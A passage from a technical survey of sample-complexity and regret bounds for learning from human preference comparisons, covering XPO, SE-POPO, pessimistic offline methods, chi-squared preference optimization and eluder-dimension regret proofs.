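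Any sensible answer beats gibberish, so a label comparing the two only confirms what was already clear. Similarly, a chess beginner who loses to both a club player and a grandmaster learns little about which opponent is stronger.

This matters for online algorithms that draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, the reference policy's response becomes a worse point of comparison.

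### The exponential factor in published bounds

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the 2024 algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to DPO, samples in this way. Its theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the best policy it produces has a suboptimality of at most order

(V_max + R_max) · exp(2 · R_max) · √(C · ln(N·T/delta) · ln²(T) / T).

R_max is the reward range, V_max is the limit on the policies' log-ratios, and C is a coverage term that is part of the analysis of online exploration. The exponential factor is 7.4 for a range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√T, raising the range from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by about 9 million. The bound depends on delta only through a logarithm under the square root, so the reward range affects it far more than the confidence level does.

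The slope explains why the bound is exponential in R_max, but perhaps not why it contains exp(2R_max) rather than exp(R_max). Reward differences lie between −R_max and R_max, where the inverse slope is at most of order exp(R_max). DPO's implicit rewards can lie outside that range, but the factor V_max + R_max is large enough to cover this case. The second factor of exp(R_max) therefore looks like a result of a loose proof. Removing it would tighten the bound a great deal, though the bound would still be exponential.

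The exp(2 · eta) in the bounds from Wu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues is a separate factor that depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the slope contributes only a constant to their bounds.

### How logistic bandits avoid the worst slope

A similar problem arose earlier in logistic bandits, where the learner picks an option and sees a success or a failure whose probability is the logistic function of a hidden score. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*, recount how researchers first regarded the inverse slope, κ, as a curse, and then removed its worst-case value from the leading term of the regret. By 2022 the best bounds were of order d · √(T/κ*), where κ* is the inverse slope at the best option, so the bound is smaller when the curve is flatter there.

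The logistic function is self-concordant, so its slope changes by at most a factor of exp(|z₁ − z₂|) between two points z₁ and z₂. Once the data determine every score to within 1, a proof can replace the smallest slope over the whole range with the slope at the true score, up to a factor of e. The algorithm needs an initial exploration phase to reach this accuracy, and the worst-case slope determines how long that phase lasts. Apart from logarithmic factors, its length does not grow with T, so it adds only a lower-order term to the regret.

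That term can still be enormous. Boudart and colleagues study a more general problem with several steps and many possible outcomes, and the number of rounds in their exploration phase grows with the eighth power of the inverse slope. For an inverse slope of 150, that power is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. They say that much shorter phases are enough in practice.

The method also depends on how regret is defined. In a logistic bandit, the reward is the success itself. On a flat part of the curve, a large error in the score barely changes the chance of success, so it adds little regret. RLHF theorems usually measure regret in the hidden reward. In the example above, choosing B over A loses 2 units of reward even though the two answers do almost equally well against random characters. The bandit results therefore do not remove the exponential from RLHF bounds without further work.

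### A bonus on preferences

Chen and colleagues developed an algorithm, SE-POPO, that avoids the exponential dependence. They report that Xie and colleagues had conjectured this might be impossible. SE-POPO combines a new exploration bonus with a rule for replacing the comparison response as training progresses.

The basic routine is called POPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from a fixed policy, the sampler. It then chooses the candidate reward r that maximizes

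(log-likelihood of r) + α · (average win rate of r's Gibbs policy against the sampler, as predicted by r).

The next policy is the Gibbs policy of the chosen reward. The bonus in XPO and similar algorithms favours candidate reward functions that predict a large reward somewhere. POPO's bonus favours those that predict a high win rate, which cannot exceed 1 and which the labels measure directly. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratios, as in DPO, gives a loss that differs from DPO's by one term.

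The first theorem concerns preference regret, which is the sum over rounds of the best policy's win rate against the sampler minus the current policy's win rate. With probability at least 1 − delta, it is at most of order

√(d · T · ln(T/d) · ln(N/delta)) + (T/eta) · C_KL,

where C_KL is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. There is no R_max in this bound, because the proof never leaves the scale of probabilities.

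The bonus weight α given with the theorem seems to be inverted. It shrinks like 1/√T, but the proof has a term 2 · T · ln(N/delta)/α, which would then grow like T^1.5. With a weight of order √(T · ln(N/delta)/(d · ln(T/d))), the proof gives the stated bound.

Small preference regret does not by itself imply small reward regret. For example, B's win rate against random characters is only 0.03 percentage points below A's. The next step in the proof shows when small preference regret does imply small reward regret.

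### The preference-to-reward lemma

Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's response. If y is at most 1 unit of reward better than y′, then

R(y*) − R(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof considers three cases. By assumption, y beats y′ at most 73.1% of the time.

- If y* beats y′ at least 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 1/20. The reward loss can't exceed R_max, so the inequality holds.
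- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because y* always wins at least half its comparisons.
- Otherwise, both y and y* have rewards within 1.5 of the reward of y′. The logistic curve is steep there, with a slope of at least 0.149, so the mean value theorem gives the result.

For a reward range of 10, the lemma gives a factor of 200, while dividing by the smallest slope gives 22,000. For ranges below about 4.5, dividing by the smallest slope gives the smaller factor.

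The lemma's key condition is that y is at most 1 unit better than y′. This condition fails when the sampler is poor, and the lemma then gives no information.

### Replacing the sampler in stages

SE-POPO therefore runs POPO about R_max times. The first run uses the reference policy as the sampler. Each run returns a policy chosen at random from those it produced, which becomes the sampler for the next run.

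Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 0 and the best response earns 10. In the first run, any response with a reward above 3 wins at least 95% of its comparisons, so POPO cannot reliably find the best response. But it can find a policy that nearly always beats the sampler, which must therefore be better by at least a constant amount. The next run compares responses against this better policy. The proof shows that after k runs, with rare exceptions, the policy's responses have rewards within R_max − k of the best one, until this distance reaches 1. The condition of the lemma then holds for nearly all pairs.

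The final theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of comparisons of order

d · R_max⁷ · ln(N/delta) / ε²,

up to further logarithms. The seventh power comes from simple bookkeeping. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max, adding up the errors over the runs contributes another, and the rare exceptions contribute a third because each can cost up to R_max. Squaring these three factors to solve for the number of rounds per run gives R_max⁶, and there are about R_max runs.

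Dividing delta among the runs adds only ln(R_max) to the logarithm. With a million candidates and a reward range of 10, reducing delta from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the number of comparisons by about 24%. Doubling the reward range from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons by 128. In XPO's bound, the same doubling would multiply it by nearly 500 million through the exponential factor alone.

The theorem requires eta to grow faster than √T, so the KL penalty fades away and the result concerns plain reward. C_KL must also stay bounded, which requires the reference policy to give the best responses a reasonable probability. Finally, every candidate's preference probability must be linear in d known features. If the reward is linear instead, the probability is not, and the result needs the extension in the paper's appendix, which replaces d with a more general measure of complexity. The theorem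 does not rule out that this measure grows with the reward range.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also treats preference regret, with POPO's bonus, as the way to avoid the exponential factor.

### How SE-POPO performed on benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human annotators to supply the labels. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus.

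| Method, after three rounds | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

The reward model that labelled the training data also judged the comparisons behind the two win-rate columns. The public benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench use a different judge, usually GPT-4o.

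SE-POPO came first in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. The starting model scored 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so iterative DPO alone accounts for 26 of SE-POPO's 30-point gain. The bonus weights for XPO and SE-POPO were chosen by their performance on AlpacaEval, where SE-POPO's lead is largest. The SE-POPO paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. In XPO's original experiments, which had a similar setup, changing the random seed shifted win rates on chat benchmarks by up to 3 or 4 points. On nine academic tests, SE-POPO had the highest final score on four, XPO on three and DPO on two.

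The code also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It draws both responses from the current model, resets the reference policy after each round and leaves out the part of the bonus that requires fresh samples during training (a separate theorem covers this last simplification). The results are therefore some evidence for the bonus, but they hardly test the staged replacement of the sampler, which removes the exponential.

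A smaller experiment tests the idea behind it by running two versions of iterative DPO. One draws both responses from the latest policy, and the other draws one of them from the initial policy. After three rounds, their win rates against the initial model were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively, and their average rewards were apparently −0.02 and −2.63. The paper's table prints these two rewards the other way round, but that contradicts its text and its main results. If the order given here is right, comparing against the initial model taught the policy to beat that model and then did little to improve it further.

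### Two sampling rules that can fail

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, at least when combined with a bonus on reward.

The first example has three responses and a reference policy that chooses each with equal probability. One response has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0, but the algorithm, VPO, assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. VPO is related to XPO and measures its reward bonus against a fixed calibration policy, which in this example mostly gives the best response.

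With probability 4/9, the first round compares the two bad responses. The labels then give no information about the good one, and the bonus is largest for the candidate that assigns a reward of 0 to the good response and r_max to a bad one. The resulting Gibbs policy chooses the good response with probability at most exp(−eta · r_max), so the next round almost certainly compares the two bad responses again. The algorithm keeps repeating this comparison even though the remaining uncertainty is about how the bad responses compare with the good one.

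Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 16%, every policy is at least 0.5 below the optimum from the second round on, for about exp(eta · r_max)/2 rounds. If eta · r_max is 20, that is more than 240 million rounds. For any delta below 0.16, a valid regret bound for this algorithm must therefore grow in proportion to T over that period. The exponential comes from the Gibbs policy, not from the slope of the logistic function.

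Their second example is about the slope, and applies to algorithms that draw the second response from the reference policy. The three possible responses have rewards of 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and the reference policy gives each of the two good ones a probability of only 1/M. The current policy's response keeps beating the worthless one, so the comparisons don't show which of the two good responses is better. With probability at least 1/64, every policy after the first round is at least 0.01 below the optimum until round M or round exp(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. For M = 10,000 and r_max = 10, the total loss is about 100. This is much less dramatic than the first result, but it shows that the exponential in r_max is a real weakness of the sampling rule.

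### Comparing each policy with the one before it

Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous policy. Their bonus measures a candidate's promised value relative to the latest policy, whereas VPO's bonus uses a fixed policy. The algorithm thus looks for responses whose advantage over the latest policy is uncertain, and the next comparison tests that advantage. As in SE-POPO, the baseline improves along with the policy, but here it changes every round.

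They analyse a single prompt with A possible responses. Without a KL penalty, the regret is of order √T times a polynomial in A and r_max. With the penalty, it grows like

T^((1 + eta)/(1 + 2 · eta)),

again times a polynomial in A, r_max and log T. In the paper's notation, where β is 1/eta, the exponent is (β + 1)/(β + 2). The bound also contains a factor of M^(1/eta), where M now measures how strongly the reference policy can favour a response that people clearly like less. For M = 10,000 and eta = 10, this factor is only 2.5.

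Earlier algorithms had regret of order √T but with exponential factors. Removing those factors raises the exponent of T from 0.5 to 0.67 for eta = 1, 0.52 for eta = 10 and 0.505 for eta = 50. Over 10,000 rounds, these powers of T are 464, 124 and 105, compared with 100 for √T. Li and Yan cite values of 1/eta between 0.01 and 0.02 as the best reported for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The increase is negligible at those values but substantial with a heavy penalty.

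The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − O(T⁻¹⁰). This probability is fixed, so accepting a 5% chance of failure does not give a smaller bound. The restriction to one prompt and a list of A responses is more serious. The bound grows at least as fast as A², and a language model has far too many possible responses for that to be useful. SE-POPO's theorem covers many prompts and general candidate classes, but it only limits the loss of the final policy. During its early runs, SE-POPO may give responses almost R_max worse than the best.

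Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids exponential factors must have a slower rate in T when the KL penalty is fixed. They give an intuitive reason but no proof, and they leave open whether their own exponent is the best possible. SE-POPO does not contradict the conjecture, because its theorem requires the penalty to vanish.

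## What can be guaranteed from a fixed set of comparisons?

The remedies in the previous section all collect new comparisons as the policy improves. Developers often have only a fixed dataset of labelled comparisons, a setting known as offline learning. An offline algorithm cannot collect the comparisons its dataset lacks, but it can avoid favoring responses that the dataset covers poorly. The theorems below show how much this caution helps. They measure suboptimality in expected reward, without a KL penalty. A later section explains how including the penalty in the objective can make suboptimality shrink faster.

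### A confidence region for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and response. For a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network without its last layer. For each comparison, let x be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and let Σ be the average of x·xᵀ over the n comparisons. Σ is large in directions where the compared responses often differed.

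The theorem concerns the maximum likelihood estimate θ_est of the true parameter vector θ. With probability at least 1 − delta,

(θ_est − θ)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ_est − θ) ≤ c² · [(d + ln(1/delta)) / (kappa² · n) + λB²].

Here c is an unspecified constant, kappa is the slope constant, B is the maximum length of the parameter vector, and λ is a small positive number. The parameters that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid is short in directions the comparisons cover well and long in others.

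The proof uses the fact that the log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least kappa along the directions in Σ. Its gradient at the true parameters is pure label noise, with a squared size of order (d + ln(1/delta))/n. The estimate's distance from the truth is therefore at most about the size of this gradient divided by kappa. Because the labels cannot influence which queries come next, this bound has only d where the self-normalized bound from the second section had d times a logarithm of the number of rounds.

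The term λB² matters when the comparisons leave some direction completely unexplored, so Σ has no inverse. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that λ must then shrink like 1/n. If λ were fixed at 0.01 with B = 1, the ellipsoid's radius would never fall below 0.1 · c, however many labels annotators supplied.

They also compute kappa over a wider range of reward differences than the printed lemma of Zhu and colleagues. The wider range is correct because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, and the lemma's proof uses it too. The correction nearly doubles the radius when L and B are 1 and multiplies it by about 146 when their product is 5. In an experiment by Latham and Moharrami on about 74,000 comparisons, the longer of two fitted parameter vectors had a length of about 116. At that length, kappa is around 10⁻¹⁰¹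 and the formula gives no usable bound, although most pairs in the dataset probably lie on a much steeper part of the curve.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible value

Zhu and colleagues build a *pessimistic* policy from the ellipsoid. For each policy, the algorithm finds the lowest expected reward that any parameter vector in the ellipsoid gives it, relative to a fixed baseline. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a policy with average feature vector φ, the lowest value is

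Low = θ_est · (φ − v) − radius · ‖φ − v‖,

where v is the baseline's feature vector. The norm is the one from the self-normalized bound, with Σ + λI as its matrix.

The regret bound takes three lines. With J also measured relative to the baseline,

J(best) − J(chosen) = [J(best) − Low(best)] + [Low(best) − Low(chosen)] + [Low(chosen) − J(chosen)]

≤ J(best) − Low(best)

≤ 2 · radius · ‖φ_best − v‖.

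The second bracket is at most zero because the algorithm picked the policy with the highest Low. The third is at most zero on the good event, when the ellipsoid contains the true parameter and so every policy's true value is at least its Low. The bound therefore depends on the uncertainty about the best policy but not on the estimation error of the chosen one.

The norm ‖φ_best − v‖ measures coverage. Suppose the best policy differs from the baseline by one unit along a single direction, a fraction f of the comparisons test exactly that direction, and the rest are orthogonal to it. With λ = 0, the norm is 1/√f, so the bound shrinks like 1/√(f · n). If only 1% of the comparisons are relevant, 10,000 comparisons give about the same bound as 100 relevant ones.

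The baseline is needed because annotators reveal only differences between responses. If every response shares a feature, the comparisons give no information about it, so the value of any single response measured from zero is completely uncertain. Subtracting the feature vector of a typical response removes the shared feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

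They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For every method, there is some problem with coverage norm at most Λ on which its expected suboptimality is at least order Λ · √(d/n). The proof uses only problems whose rewards lie in a narrow range, so it does not settle the dependence on kappa.

Annotators sometimes rank K responses at once. OpenAI split each such ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs when it trained InstructGPT, and Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this practice. In their bound n counts rankings, so the 21 comparisons from a ranking of seven responses add only one to n. The extra comparisons tighten the bound only if they improve coverage.

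### One misleading label

The greedy alternative is to pick the policy that maximizes the estimate. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which this fails at every sample size. For a concrete version, suppose that a response may cite an invented source, which lowers the reward by 1, and may include a summary, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Invented source | Summary | True reward |
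|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, so the value of a summary can be estimated precisely. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about invented sources. Response 2 wins it with probability 27%. When that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate assigns a high value to invented sources, and the greedy policy chooses response 1 and loses one unit of reward.

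More data about summaries cannot correct this error. In about 27% of runs, for any sizeable n, the greedy policy's suboptimality is at least 1, so no upper bound below 1 can hold with probability 1 − delta when delta is under about 0.27.

Under pessimism, the single label counts as weak evidence, since even a response that loses 95% of its comparisons wins one in twenty. In the theorem, the coverage norm for response 1 is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the radius, so response 1's lowest plausible value stays poor. The norm for response 4 is close to 1. With response 3 as the baseline, the pessimistic policy gives response 3 at first, losing 0.1, and switches to response 4 once the data show that summaries help. At a margin of two standard errors, about 1,600 comparisons are typically enough for the switch.

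Zhu and colleagues suggest that the same failure underlies overoptimization, in which a model's true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising. The example shows that chance and poor coverage alone can cause overoptimization, even when the reward class contains the true reward function.

### Coverage in a general class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general reward classes by replacing the ellipsoid with a confidence set around the maximum likelihood estimate. For N candidate rewards, and for comparisons of two responses drawn independently from the reference policy, the likelihood argument from the second section gives a bound of this kind:

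1. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ln(2N/delta) of the maximum. By Markov's inequality for likelihood ratios and a union bound, the true reward survives with probability at least 1 − delta/2.
2. With probability at least 1 − delta/2, the preference probabilities of every surviving candidate then have an expected squared error of at most 3 · ln(2N/delta)/n. Dividing by kappa² turns this into a squared error in reward differences.
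3. This error holds for responses from the reference policy. For another policy π, weight each response by π/π_ref and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average error grows by a factor of at most √C(π), where C(π) is the average of π/π_ref over the responses of π.

The three-line argument then gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

suboptimality ≤ (1/kappa) · √(3 · C(best) · ln(2N/delta) / n).

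In the original "Why is the sky blue?" example, the reference policy gives response A 20% of the time, so the policy that always answers A has C = 5. With a million candidates and delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.82 for 10,000 comparisons, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. With a million comparisons, it falls to 0.082. If the reference policy gave A once in 10,000 attempts, a bound of 0.082 would take 2 billion comparisons.

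A greedy policy's bound has a second term with C(chosen) in place of C(best). Nobody knows in advance which policy will be chosen, so the analysis must assume the largest C of any policy, which is one over the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. Coverage is called *single-policy* when a bound needs only C(best) and *all-policy* when it needs the maximum. The four-response example shows that a dataset can easily have single-policy coverage without all-policy coverage.

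A single-policy bound holds against any policy, not only the best one. If the reference policy covers the best policy poorly, the pessimistic policy still competes with the best of the policies that the data cover well. When the reference policy is the baseline, its lowest value is exactly zero, so the pessimistic policy is never worse than the reference on the good event.

Latham and Moharrami use similar caution to protect a second group of people, whose expected reward must not fall below a threshold. One of their algorithms raises the threshold by the possible estimation error, so on the good event, any policy it returns satisfies the original constraint under the true reward. If it finds no policy that meets the raised threshold, it returns none. The threshold needs a calibrated zero point, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

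The algorithm must find the worst surviving reward for every policy it considers, which is computationally intractable for general classes. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a sample-complexity bound without explicitly building the set of surviving rewards. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, is closer to methods developers already use.

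### A small change to DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* introduces χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Let w be the probability a policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. DPO's implicit reward is β · ln w, where β is 1/eta. χPO replaces ln w with w + ln w and clips the difference between two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

The extra w adds a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. This equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so it grows with the same coverage quantity that controls the error. If ε is the root-mean-square error in reward differences under the reference policy, the estimate for a policy π can be too high by at most √C(π) · ε. Subtracting a penalty of β · C(π)/2 leaves an overestimate of at most ε²/(2β) for every policy. This removes the dependence on C(chosen) without an explicit confidence set.

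A KL penalty cannot control the error in the same way, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference probability. If a policy always gives one response whose reference probability is 1 in 10,000, the error can reach 100 · ε, while the KL divergence is only 9.2.

With the best choice of β, the suboptimality of χPO against any policy π is, with probability at least 1 − delta, at most of order

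V_max · exp(2 · R_max) · √(C(π) · ln(N/delta) / n).

R_max is again the reward range, and V_max bounds the implicit reward differences. N is the number of policies, as it is for DPO, but the policy class must now contain the optimal policy for the new objective.

The best β depends on C(π), which is unknown. A default of order √(ln(N/δ)/n) works for all comparison policies at once, but the bound then scales with C(π) instead of √C(π). For C(π) = 100, the bound is ten times larger, so the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

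An example from the paper shows the difference from DPO. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a bad response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the bad one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the two candidate reward functions differ on which one has the reward of 1. With a probability of about 13.5%, none of the n comparisons includes either rare response. The labels then fit both candidates equally well, and the estimate may be the wrong one.

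The table assumes this has happened with n = 10,000. The loss is relative to always giving the safe response.

| β (1/eta) | DPO: worthless rare response | DPO: loss | χPO: worthless rare response | χPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.05% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.0012 |

Both policies start from the same wrong reward. DPO multiplies the rare response's probability by an exponential of that reward, while under χPO that factor can grow only in proportion to 1/β. DPO does well here at β = 0.1, so this example alone isn't enough to rule DPO out. In general, though, a penalty that heavy prevents a policy from exploiting smaller differences in reward. The paper's appendix gives a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works well for DPO.

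At β = 0.05, DPO also cuts the safe response's probability from 50% to 31% and the bad response's to nearly zero. Every response in the dataset loses probability to one that no annotator saw. Practitioners have observed that DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, and this example offers one explanation. A common remedy, adding a term that rewards imitation of the reference policy's responses, fails on the same example.

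### Nonlinear reward models

The ellipsoid theorem assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole reward network. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that does not shrink as n grows. This term is proportional to the reward's curvature in the parameters, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes it. (A different group developed SE-POPO.) The paper's bound goes to zero like √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. For linear rewards, it also replaces the unspecified constant c with explicit numbers. With d = 10, n = 10,000, delta = 0.05, a slope constant of 0.197 and λ = 0, the radius is 0.28.

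The nonlinear result requires a large enough sample and parameters that lie in a sufficiently small ball, a condition that suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch. The matrix Σ, now built from the gradients of the reward differences, must also have a smallest eigenvalue above zero. Because Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices, this requires at least as many comparisons as parameters. For a reward network with billions of parameters, the theorem would therefore require billions of comparisons.

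The eigenvalue condition requires the data to cover every direction, a form of all-policy coverage, which is why Chen and colleagues can guarantee convergence without pessimism. Latham and Moharrami show that, for unit-length features and independently drawn responses, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 2/d. A linear-reward bound that relies on this eigenvalue therefore grows at least in proportion to d, even though the explicit factor in the original theorem is only √d.

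The finite-class bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it requires a measure of the class's size, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. Neither approach yet gives a bound that is both computable and informative for a large reward model.

### Labels on whole trajectories

So far a response has counted as one decision. Many tasks involve a sequence of decisions, called a *trajectory*, and annotators judge only the result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask when these labels are enough to learn good individual decisions.

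Their main setting has H steps, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximize the expected sum. Each trajectory first comes with a single noisy score for the total. The algorithm, OPAC, fits per-step rewards to the scores and evaluates each policy pessimistically. If the candidate classes are rich enough, its suboptimality is, with probability at least 1 − delta and up to logarithms, at most of order

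H² · √(C_step / n).

C_step is the largest ratio, at any step, of how often the best policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action to how often the data-collecting policy does. Per-step coverage is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole trajectories. For example, if the data come from 20 fair choices between two actions, the ratio is 2 at each step but about a million for a particular sequence of 20 choices.

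Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for problems with constant coverage and deterministic transitions. Reaching a fixed error ε therefore takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. The known lower bound for data with a reward label at every step is H³/ε², and the additional factor of H comes from compressing H rewards into one score. If the allowed error is instead a fixed fraction of the maximum total reward, the number of trajectories needed grows only like H².

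Preferences between two trajectories give the same leading rate, up to constants that depend on the comparison model. With a fixed preference curve, these constants may grow exponentially with H, because the two trajectories' total rewards can differ by as much as H.

The result depends on the total being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, like a lock with H binary dials. Per-step coverage is still at most 2, but almost every trajectory fails, and a failure gives hardly any information about which step was wrong. Any offline method then has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least

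¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1 − H)).

Getting below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 trajectories for H = 20 and more than 270 billion for H = 40. Pessimism cannot help because the labels do not contain the needed information.

Between these extremes, the number of trajectories needed stays polynomial in H if different per-step rewards produce measurably different final labels and those differences persist when the algorithm works backwards through the steps to compute values. The theorem also requires a known rule for combining the steps into the final outcome. Zhan and colleagues allow the reward to be an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory, but their guarantee requires the data to cover the target policy's trajectories.

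## How is regret bounded when the algorithm chooses what to compare?

An online algorithm chooses which responses annotators compare, so it can fill gaps in its data, but it incurs regret when the responses it tries are poor. Offline methods are cautious, whereas online algorithms are usually *optimistic*, meaning that they choose responses by the highest value consistent with the labels so far. If that value is right, the responses are good, and if it is too high, the new labels tend to correct it. Optimism gives regret of order √T even without a KL penalty, and adding the penalty can make regret grow much more slowly.

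### Optimism about a pair

The proof starts from the likelihood bound. In every round, the algorithm compares each candidate reward's predicted preference probabilities with those of the maximum likelihood estimate. It keeps the candidate if the squared differences over the queries so far sum to at most 2 · ln(N/delta). The kept candidates form a confidence set, and the good event is that this set contains the true reward in every round. The good event has probability at least 1 − delta.

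Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the algorithm measures uncertainty about pairs of responses rather than single responses. Let the width w(x, x′) be the largest amount by which any two surviving candidates differ in their values of R(x) − R(x′).

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both responses with a single rule. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair that maximizes

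R_est(x) + R_est(x′) + w(x, x′).

Suppose the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the widths are 0.4 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. Then A against B scores 1.9, B against C scores 1.4, and A against C scores 1.3. A against itself scores 1.6, with a width of zero because the difference between a response and itself is always zero. The rule picks A against B, since both look good and their order is unclear.

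To bound the regret, let x* be the best response and (x, x′) the chosen pair. The algorithm could have picked (x*, x) instead, so

R_est(x′) + w(x, x′) ≥ R_est(x*) + w(x*, x).

On the good event, the true reward and the estimate both lie in the confidence set, so they disagree about R(x*) − R(x) by at most w(x*, x). Combining the two facts gives

R(x*) − R(x) ≤ R_est(x′) − R_est(x) + w(x, x′).

The same inequality holds with x and x′ exchanged. In the average of the two, the estimates cancel, which leaves

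average regret of the round ≤ w(x, x′).

If GINOP ever compares a response with itself, the width is zero, so on the good event that response must be the best one.

Other algorithms pick the two responses in stages. Some choose a leader and then a challenger based on that leader, while others first list the plausible winners and then compare the two whose order is least certain. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* treats the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other reacts.

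### Counting the surprises

The widths must now shrink as labels arrive. A label on one pair narrows the width of another pair only if the candidates link the two. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how strong these links are.

A query is ε-independent of earlier queries if there are two candidates whose squared disagreements on the earlier queries sum to at most ε² but which disagree by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension d at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every query is ε′-independent of those before it.

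If each comparison reveals the exact difference in reward, at most two comparisons among three responses can be surprising, because the differences between A and B and between B and C determine the difference between A and C. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is about the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor. It can be much larger for other classes. If a class has N = 1,000,000 candidate reward functions, and each gives a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to all others, then learning that one response has a reward of 0 reveals almost nothing about the rest. The eluder dimension is therefore about a million, although ln(N) is only about 14. A small ln(N) guarantees accurate estimates on past queries but does not guarantee low regret.

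Any two surviving candidates are close to the estimate on past queries, so they are also close to each other. Their squared disagreements in preference probability sum to at most 8 · ln(N/delta). In units of reward, the limit is

B = 8 · ln(N/delta) / kappa².

The key lemma limits the number of rounds, m, in which the chosen pair has a width above ε.

1. Take the queries from those rounds in order and put each one into a group where it is ε-independent of the queries already there. No group can hold more than d queries. If there are k groups and more than k · d queries, some query fits into none of them.
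2. Two surviving candidates disagree by more than ε on that query. Since it is not independent of any group, their squared disagreements within each group must add up to more than ε².
3. Their past disagreements therefore total more than k · ε². This total cannot exceed B, so k is less than B/ε², and m is at most d · (B/ε² + 1).

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a closely related lemma a pigeonhole principle. In that lemma, the eluder dimension limits the ratio of errors on new queries to errors on past ones.

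The lemma also bounds the sum of the squared widths. If the rounds are sorted from the largest width to the smallest, the squared width in position i is at most d · B/(i − d) for i above d. Adding these up gives a total of about d · B · ln(T). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T widths is at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares, so

Regret(T) is at most about √(T · d · B · ln T), which is of order (1/kappa) · √(d · T · ln(N/delta) · ln T).

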